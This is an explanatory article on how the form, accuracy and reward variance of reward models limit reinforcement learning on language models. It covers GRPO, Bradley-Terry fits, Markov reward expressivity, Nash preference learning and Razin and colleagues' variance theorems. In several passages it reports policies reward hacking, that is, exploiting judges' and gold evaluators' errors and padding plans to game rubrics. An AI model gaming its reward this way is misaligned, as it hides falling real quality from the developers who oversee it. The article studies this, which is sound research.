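# Does the expressiveness of reward models limit reinforcement learning on large pretrained models?

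## What does it mean for a reward model to be expressive?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempts and making the high-scoring ones more likely. It comes after pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Between the two stages, developers usually fine-tune the network on example conversations so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing text. If the resulting model attempts a hard problem many times, some attempts will be much better than others, which gives reinforcement learning something to select from.

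The gains from reinforcement learning can be large. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped the fine-tuning, and rewarded it for correct final answers in a fixed format. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek concluded that the pretrained model already had the latent ability, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

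Most tasks people give language models have no reliable verifier, so another model has to score the answers. This reward model, or judge, may be too crude, too weak or too narrow to recognise a good answer. Whether that limits training depends on what one means by an "expressive" reward, and people use the word in several ways.

### The objective, and one step of training

The model under training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual objective as

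$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the policy's answers over the training prompts. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$, so it grows as the policy drifts from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty should preserve what the model learned earlier and discourage it from exploiting the reward model's errors. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set it to zero by default because they saw no benefit.

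A common algorithm for climbing this objective is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, the policy samples four answers, and a judge marks them 8, 6, 5 and 5 out of 9. (The numbers are invented.) The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.22. GRPO turns each mark $r_i$ into an "advantage":

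$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The four advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers the probability of every token in the last two. The second answer's reward equals the average, so it has no effect in either direction. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability. The policy then samples new answers and the cycle repeats. In DeepSeek's run, each of the 10,400 steps used 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

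The advantages depend only on the differences between the judge's marks, so marks of 98, 96, 95 and 95 would have produced the same advantages. Four equal marks would have made every advantage zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence in the best answer is reinforced as much as the sentence that made it the best.

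### Tasks without an answer key

A verifiable reward comes from a check against ground truth. DeepSeek's system compared final answers to math problems with the known answers and ran code against test cases. The company did not use learned reward models for these tasks because its researchers had seen policies learn to exploit them in long training runs.

An essay has no comparable answer to check. Its quality is partly a matter of taste, and it usually has to meet several requirements at once, which a right-or-wrong match cannot separate, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out. Medical answers contain checkable facts, but a good one must also suit the person asking and convey the right degree of urgency, which a match against a stored answer cannot measure. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, therefore relies on 48,562 criteria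 that physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations, with 262 physicians taking part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A research plan could in principle be checked by carrying it out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, rejected that route as slow and expensive, and in medicine infeasible, and had a model grade the plans instead.

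In all these cases training optimises a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that the developers want. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called the reward model "just a vibe check", a measure of what looks good to human raters. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. When DeepSeek trained a policy with its own helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while the policy got worse at competitive programming problems. In the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the company used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

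### Where the judge's score comes from

The classic judge is a scalar reward model: a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the preferred one. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training from human feedback, derives the fitting procedure from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

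$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers score one point apart, the formula predicts that raters will choose the higher one 73% of the time, rising to 95% if the answers are three points apart. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over the pairs. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero, which suits GRPO well enough. The labels can also come from a model instead of people. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs labelled by an earlier DeepSeek model, which judged each pair four times.

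A generative reward model drops the extra layer and gives its verdict in text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares a version that outputs only the letter of the better answer with one that first writes out its reasoning (a reasoning judge). Other generative judges score each answer separately. Liu and colleagues' judges give a score from 0 to 9, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Two answers that would both get a 7 can therefore receive slightly different rewards. Because a generative judge is still a working language model, developers can also combine it with other techniques such as document retrieval (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*).

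### Four things "expressive" can mean

A reward model can be inexpressive because the form of its reward limits which goals it can represent. A scalar reward model gives each answer a single number, so it must rank all answers in one order. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, and a larger network or cleaner data would not help.

More often the complaint is about the judge's knowledge and ability to detect errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from school-level mathematics. A small policy wrote a fluent solution that ended by adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, accepted the answer. An accept-or-reject output was adequate for this task, but the judge missed the mistake.

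A knowledgeable judge can still guide training poorly if it gives similar rewards to the answers the current policy produces. Reward variance measures how much rewards differ across the policy's likely responses. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was accurate on a fixed set of test answers, but late in training it gave almost the same reward to every answer within a group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters kept its rewards more spread out, and an outside evaluator rated the policy trained with it best. The paper checked this spread on only eight groups of four answers per judge, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

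In the last sense, expressiveness is how much information the learner receives per attempt. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, however long the answer is. An error message can identify the line of code that failed, and a critique can explain what to change.

A judge can be expressive in one of these senses but not in another. One reasoning judge that Liu and colleagues trained wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning before each mark, but the policy received only the mark. Judges that use a rubric (a list of weighted written criteria) have the same limitation. In the medical training tasks in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), a judge checks roughly a dozen criteria per answer, and a weighted sum combines the verdicts into the single number used for training. So when reasoning or rubrics improve the policy in an experiment, that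 is evidence that better judgement helps, but it leaves open whether giving the policy more information than a single number would have helped.

### Three ways a poor reward can limit training

The reward may have its maximum in the wrong place, so that training works as designed but produces a policy nobody wanted. Goel and colleagues saw a mild case in early experiments, where research plans grew much longer during training. Longer plans are more likely to address each item in the rubric, and language-model judges tend to favour length anyway. Goel and colleagues fixed this by changing the reward to penalise plans that exceeded a length limit.

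Razin and colleagues proved that even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can almost stall training if it gives nearly the same reward to the answers the policy is likely to produce. Training would eventually succeed with more steps, but the number needed may be impractical.

Training may also help up to a point and then do harm. Early on, the easiest way to raise the proxy reward is to write better answers, but later it is to exploit the judge's mistakes. This still requires a reward with its maximum in the wrong place, but a developer who stops at the right moment keeps a real improvement. That moment is hard to recognise because the proxy reward keeps rising after it.

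These limits can produce the same final score but need different remedies. Slow learning calls for longer training, a turning point calls for stopping sooner, and a wrong maximum calls for changing the reward. The following sections therefore test these limits, and the four senses of expressiveness, separately.

### The gold evaluator

Detecting when a proxy reward diverges from real quality requires measuring real quality repeatedly throughout training, and collecting that many human ratings costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They trained policies against the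 proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. They interpreted this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Many later experiments copy the design with stronger models. Liu and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to label the training data for their judges and to score the finished policies. Others use the gold evaluator only to assess the results, not to train the judge. Plesner and colleagues average the scores of three frontier models from different companies, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a panel of three.

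With this design, researchers can measure the gap between proxy and "truth" exactly, at any point in training, by running a model. Its weakness is that the gold evaluator is also a model, with its own blind spots. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge this, placing their reference judges below an unattainable "oracle" and warning that the judges may share biases. In their small human check, two experts reviewed 50 verdicts from one of the three models and found no errors.

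In the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues the problem is easier to see. Their gold evaluator learned from votes on stories posted to Reddit, and on held-out pairs of human-written stories it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. That figure does not cover the stories that a policy writes after hundreds of steps of optimisation. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from a policy at its peak gold rating began with the same opening line. And when the experimenters took two sets of stories that the gold evaluator had rated clearly apart and showed them to a different judge, the favoured set won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The gold evaluator and the proxies also came from one model family, Qwen3, so some of their agreement may be shared taste. (Liu and colleagues chose their gold evaluator from outside the Qwen3 family for this reason.)

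Policies can also exploit errors in a gold evaluator from a different family. Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained earned very high gold scores this way, which the team discovered by reading the outputs. A high gold score is therefore weaker evidence than a low one. When the gold score falls as the proxy score rises, something has probably gone wrong, but when both rise, the policy may have improved or may have found an error that the proxy and the gold evaluator share.

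One way to get a gold standard that a policy cannot exploit is to use problems with known answers and hide the answers from the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* does this with mathematics, where the gold standard is whether the solution is correct. But mathematics then has to serve as a proxy for tasks like essays and medical advice, where a judge's mistakes may be quite different.

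## Which goals can a single score not represent?

The theory of reinforcement learning starts from the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If it is false, a scalar reward model may be unable to represent what people want. Researchers have proved that the strong form of the hypothesis is false. But most of their counterexamples concern agents that collect rewards step by step, and are much weaker for a language model that writes one answer and receives one reward. For language models, the limitations come mostly from how developers learn the score and from rewards that only separate right from wrong.

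### Goals that defeat a step-by-step reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies small artificial worlds in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward at each step. It considers only Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current state and action. The paper defines a task in three ways (as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of steps) and proves that each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

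One goal that a single score cannot represent involves two states, left and right, and two actions. The agent should take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other, but it doesn't matter which state gets which action. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, because one policy takes action 1 there and the other takes action 2. An agent that takes action 1 in both states is therefore also optimal, although the task forbids it.

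These failures also occur outside hand-picked cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in worlds with a few states and actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward. This happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike.

Using several rewards can represent some goals that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solved the two-state example with two rewards and a minimum total for each. Every time the agent takes action 2, the first reward is +1 and the second is −1. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, an agent that always takes action 2 totals 10 and −10, and an agent that never does totals 0 and 0. Miura set the minimums at 2 and −8, so both agents fail and both acceptable policies pass. The minimum on the second reward in effect limits how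 often the agent can take action 2, which maximising a single reward cannot do. Miura proved that this approach works for any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one, but it may require as many reward dimensions as there are unacceptable policies.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test. Since training rarely finds the optimal policy, they required the reward to rank all policies correctly, and they found three families of goals that mostly fail:

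- **Several objectives.** A single reward can reproduce a weighted sum of objectives and nothing else. It cannot express "make the worst-scoring objective as good as possible" or "maximise the second objective once the first reaches a threshold", except in degenerate cases.
- **Aversion to risk.** Someone may prefer a certain 5 points to a coin flip for 11. No Markov reward reproduces the standard forms of this preference across all possible sequences of steps.
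- **What the agent could have done.** "Always be able to return to the start" is a demand about possibilities. For any one known environment a suitable reward exists, but no single reward works in all of them.

The problem nearly disappears under a weaker test, where the reward only has to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal. Skalse and Abate note that such a Markov reward always exists.

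### What changes when the model gives one complete answer

A judge that scores a finished answer can use the whole history. For example, a rule might allow an essay to use British or American spelling but not to mix them. This rule has the same structure as the two-state example, and a reward computed from each word in isolation could not express it. A judge that reads the whole essay can lower the score for mixed spelling. Formally, the complete answer is one action, and its reward can be any function of the text.

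The result about risk also does not apply to text generation. If one answer is certain to earn 5 points and another is equally likely to earn 11 or nothing, the second has the higher average (5.5). If the reward is instead the square root of the points, the certain answer has the higher average, 2.24 to 1.66. Skalse and Abate allow for this exception in tree-shaped environments, where paths never rejoin, but they set it aside because using it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Text generation is such a tree, and each new token extends the text in a known way. A judge can likewise combine accuracy and clarity in any way, for instance by taking the lower of the two scores.

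Goals that concern the policy as a whole are harder to represent with a single score. Expected reward is an average over answers, so a policy that chooses between two answers by coin flip scores halfway between them and never above both. Suppose a developer has two groups of users, each served by a different answer, and wants the worst-served group to be served as well as possible. The coin flip serves each group half the time, whereas always giving the same answer never serves one of them. The coin flip is therefore better by the developer's standard, but no score for individual answers can rank it above both answers.

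Requiring consistency across conversations, such as choosing one spelling and keeping it everywhere, raises the two-state problem again if the judge sees only one conversation at a time. For a model that edits files or runs programs over many steps, whether it could have undone its changes depends on the computer system as well as the transcript.

### A score for almost any target policy

With the KL penalty from the previous section, the single score becomes far more flexible. Let $J(\pi)$ stand for that section's objective on a single prompt, with $\lambda$ as the penalty weight and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the starting model. Consider the policy that multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

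$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \lambda\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \lambda\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Dymetman (2026) uses this result in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* to describe training as matching a target distribution instead of maximizing a reward.

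The formula also runs backwards. Pick any target policy $q$ that gives positive probability to the same answers as the starting model, and set

$$r(y) = \lambda\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The optimal policy is then exactly $q$. Suppose the starting model gives three answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the developer wants 20%, 20% and 60%, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Scores of −0.125, 0 and 0.179 make the developer's distribution optimal. A score can even make the coin flip between the two groups of users optimal, although that score will not rank every other policy as the developer would.

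So a single score can represent any such target policy. The difficulty is learning the right score. Writing down this $r$ requires knowing how probable the ideal model would make each answer, and a developer who knew that would have little need for a reward model. The right score also depends on the starting model. Dymetman calculates that, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, reaching 90% correct takes a penalty weight of 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it is right half the time.

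The result also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the target. At $\lambda = 0.1$, raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one half takes a score only about 2.7 points above the constant, but the policy will practically never produce that answer and so will practically never receive the reward. The construction also needs a KL penalty, which some developers leave out, as Liu and colleagues did by default.

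### Three consistent raters and a cycle

Developers usually learn scores from comparisons, and that step can destroy information. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three raters, each of whom has a perfectly consistent ranking of three answers:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | C | A | B |
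| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | A | B | C |

Three raters compare answers A, B and C. Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and raters 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Each answer beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin.

Munos and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry fit matches each answer's predicted average win rate to its actual one. Here every answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so its average win rate is a half. Equal scores predict a half for every answer, so with equal numbers of comparisons the fit gives A, B and C the same score. Every advantage under GRPO is then zero. A policy that initially answered A 80% of the time would keep doing so, although two of the three raters prefer C to A.

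Uneven data produce a ranking, but an arbitrary one. Suppose half of the answers in the comparison data are A, and B and C make up a quarter each. The fit now puts C about 0.17 points above A and B about 0.17 below A, because C is often compared with A, which it usually beats. Training would move the policy towards C. If the developer then collected new comparisons from this policy, C would be overrepresented and B would score highest.

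The example from Munos and colleagues shows that pooling the preferences of consistent people can create a cycle, but not how often this happens with real answers. They leave open the question of whether individual people have cyclic preferences, which psychologists have studied since at least 1969.

### Preference models that allow cycles

A judge that reads two answers together and picks one is free to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The cost is that comparing every pair among $K$ answers takes on the order of $K^2$ judgements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by having the model read each answer once and output a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest case the list has two numbers, which place the answer as an arrow on a flat surface. The model's preference between two answers depends on the lengths of their arrows and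 the angle between them:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = |v_A|\,|v_B|\sin(\text{angle from } v_A \text{ to } v_B)$$

If the arrows for A, B and C point to 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face, and angles are measured clockwise, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With arrows of the right length, each of these preferences is two to one. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a model, given enough dimensions, can reproduce any table of pairwise preferences. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

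Researchers built four datasets with cyclic preferences, such as honesty beating truthfulness, truthfulness beating helpfulness and helpfulness beating honesty. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences, while Bradley-Terry predicted 50% to 63%. Any single ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons in each cycle wrong, so Bradley-Terry could not have done much better than 67%. But the researchers constructed these cycles deliberately, so we can infer little about ordinary data from the result.

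The model also did better on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. The gain was 7.4 percentage points with a base language model of 2 billion parameters and 1.3 points with one of 8 billion. A single score can rank any isolated pair correctly, so these gains may come from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as the extra capacity of the output layer.

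There is only weak evidence that representing cycles improves the policy, which is what matters most here. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with general and Bradley-Terry preference models, using two algorithms and two sizes of each preference model, and had GPT-4-turbo compare the policies' answers with its own. The general preference model led to higher raw win rates in every setting, but its policies also wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. After a correction for length, the Bradley-Terry policies were ahead in 10 of 12 comparisons, including all four at the end of training.

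### A policy that no other policy beats

If preferences run in a circle, no answer is best, and training needs a different definition of success. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither of two players can gain by changing strategy:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

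For the three raters, the solution is a policy that answers A, B and C a third of the time each. A policy that always answers A loses two to one against a policy that always answers C, but no policy beats the even mixture.

In this training method, the policy writes one answer and an opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, writes another. A preference model estimates the probability that the policy's answer wins. The reward is this probability minus one half, with an added KL penalty. The policy still learns from one number per answer, but that number depends on the opponent, so the same answer can get a high reward against one opposing answer and a low reward against another. Once the policy settles, the opponent stops changing and the reward becomes an ordinary fixed score. This agrees with the earlier result that a score exists for any target policy, but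 finding that score requires first solving the game between the policy and its opponent.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the evaluator. Their best variant beat a conventionally trained policy in 60% of comparisons. A variant that played only against itself won 49%, and one that played only against the starting model won 15%. They caution that this does not show the method is better, because the two approaches used different learned models, whose quality also affects the outcome. In later work on the algorithms, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) focuses on speed and noisy human labels, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which are best known for generating images.

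### Averaging people who disagree

Munos and colleagues also argue that a Nash policy better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. If the three raters stand for groups that make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, B has the highest average win rate, 52.5%, and so gets the highest Bradley-Terry score. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always answers B, even though 65% of people prefer A to B. A small shift in group sizes would make it always give a different answer. The Nash policy answers A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, and these shares change only gradually with the group sizes.

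This advantage depends on the cycle. If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, a short answer wins 60% of its comparisons with a long one, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy writes only short answers, as the conventional policy does. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, a policy that starts from an even split and is trained on a Bradley-Terry score writes 60% short answers at $\lambda = 1$ and 98% at $\lambda = 0.1$. Neither the Nash policy nor the conventional one gives long answers specifically to the people who want them, because the pooled comparisons don't record who made which choice. A single score could serve both groups if the prompt showed which group the user belonged to and the reward model had learned to use that information.

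### Right-or-wrong rewards and diversity

Verifiable rewards are often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman points out that without a KL penalty, such a reward has infinitely many optimal policies whenever a prompt has more than one correct answer. For example, a starting model might give three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones with 25% each. A policy that always gives the first correct answer earns an average reward of 1, as does one that keeps the three in their original proportions (20%, 44% and 36%) or mixes them in any other way. Since the reward doesn't distinguish between these policies, any variety that remains after training depends on the starting model, the training algorithm and chance.

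A KL penalty breaks the tie. It multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. As the penalty weight approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out, which in this example is the 20%, 44% and 36% mixture.

Dymetman argues that real training may never reach the filtered model. A neural network may be unable to represent that model exactly, but it can easily memorise one correct answer. When the penalty is light, a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols that count as correct if the first symbol matches the last. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot represent the filtered model. At a penalty weight of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct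 sequences, and at 0.1 it put 97% on one.

Other policies of the same limited kind stayed closer to the filtered model but were less accurate. The one that best covered the correct sequences was right only 39% of the time, barely better than the starting model's 35%. Dymetman describes the collapse as a qualitative prediction and not a guarantee for larger models. The collapse fits a pattern several groups have reported, in which training on right-or-wrong rewards improves a model's first attempt but reduces the number of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts.

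A graded reward can distinguish between answers that a pass mark treats as equal. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on a task where a model draws a box around an object in an image and is scored on the box's overlap with the correct one. Policies trained on the graded score and on a pass mark of 0.5 both succeeded on roughly 78% of images when the test required an overlap of 0.5. When it required 0.75, the graded policy succeeded on about 63% and the pass-mark policy on 30%. The two policies were trained with different algorithms, but the pass-mark policy's algorithm also reached about 63% when trained with a pass mark of 0.75, so the low pass mark is the likely cause. Grading alone does not restore variety, because if one answer has the highest score and there is no KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives that answer.

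## When does a reward give the policy something to learn from?

A single score can represent almost any target policy, but training has to reach that target in small steps. Each step depends on how the rewards differ among the answers the policy currently gives. If those rewards are nearly equal, training can almost stall, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

### Accuracy and reward variance

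Razin and colleagues study two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the same order as the true reward does. Reward variance reflects the size of the gaps. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$, it equals

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers from the policy. Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a bad one equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.501 and 0.500. Both are perfectly accurate, but the second has a million times less variance.

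Their first theorem sets a minimum training time. For the average reward to rise by a given amount, training needs at least

$$t \;\geq\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the starting policy. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum tenfold. The bound applies to gains in the true reward as well as in the proxy, with or without a KL penalty. The factor $C$ depends on the size of the gain, the penalty weight, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The actual time can be much longer than the minimum.

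### Why small gaps mean small steps

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the average reward fastest. Leaving out the KL penalty, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Each answer pulls the parameters towards making itself more or less likely, in proportion to its distance from the average. If no likely answer is far from the average, every pull is weak. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use a standard inequality to show that the gradient can be no longer than the standard deviation of the rewards times a constant. In the example with two answers, if one parameter controls the choice between them, the gradient is a quarter of the gap: 0.25 for the first reward model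 and 0.00025 for the second.

Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink along with the variance, so a gradient that starts small stays small for a long time. Without this result, a small initial gradient wouldn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow after a few steps.

Multiplying every reward by 1,000 is unlikely to help the policy learn, because in practice training estimates the gradient from a handful of sampled answers, and larger rewards also multiply the sampling noise. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling rewards did not change their results.

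### Accurate but slow, inaccurate but fast

Razin and colleagues conclude that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes a given improvement take arbitrarily long, while some very inaccurate one produces it fairly quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above the rest and ranks the rest in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. It works only because the answer it favours is good, and training takes longer the rarer that answer is under the starting policy. A reward model that favoured a bad answer would train the policy towards that answer just as quickly.

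Second, the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, two reward models might each give a reward of 1 to a different good answer and −1 to every other answer. A policy that already gives the first answer fairly often but rarely gives the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse can be true for another policy of the same average quality.

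The proofs of these two results use tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. In a real network, learning about one answer also changes the probability of similar answers. All three theorems also assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients, which would require averaging over every possible answer.

The size of the gaps between rewards matters in reinforcement learning, but not in best-of-N sampling. There, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, so only the order of the rewards counts. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. Similarly, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found in experiments that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted best-of-N results, but that reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from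 the same model lineage.

### Experiments with real language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on policies of up to about 3 billion parameters and reward models of up to 8 billion. In the main experiment, they used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, as the policy and ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its rewards divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks the answers to any prompt.

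On a common scale, the sixth model's rewards had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five proxies. The proxies ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly, yet the true reward rose much faster in training with less accurate models than with the perfectly accurate sixth model. Unaltered ArmoRM had a variance of 0.26, and in the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

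Variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the early gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the early gain in true reward. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was an artificial case that removed nearly all the signal from half of the prompts. In four variants of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation with the gain in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy correlated better with that gain than variance alone in every version, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.94.

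A second experiment compared four public reward models. The numbers are gains in the true reward:

| Policy | GRM, Gemma version (2B) | GRM, Llama version (3B) | Tulu (8B) | RM-Gemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

The 8-billion-parameter reward model was the best of the four for one version of Llama and the worst for the other. RM-Gemma had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was also the least accurate, and little of that gain carried over to the true reward. For Pythia, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the best result. When Razin and colleagues switched to GRPO, the four reward models performed almost equally well on the fine-tuned Llama.

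### Later tests

Wang and colleagues examined reward variance in agents that act over several turns. They sorted training prompts into six groups by variance and measured how much of the gradient came from the reward and how much came from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. The reward gradient grew with variance, while the gradient from the other two terms stayed flat. On low-variance prompts, the updates therefore mostly follow terms unrelated to the task, and the agent drifts towards stock reasoning that barely depends on the prompt. Training only on the highest-variance prompts improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code. These results support the link between variance and useful updates, although the comparison is between prompts under a given reward, not between reward models.

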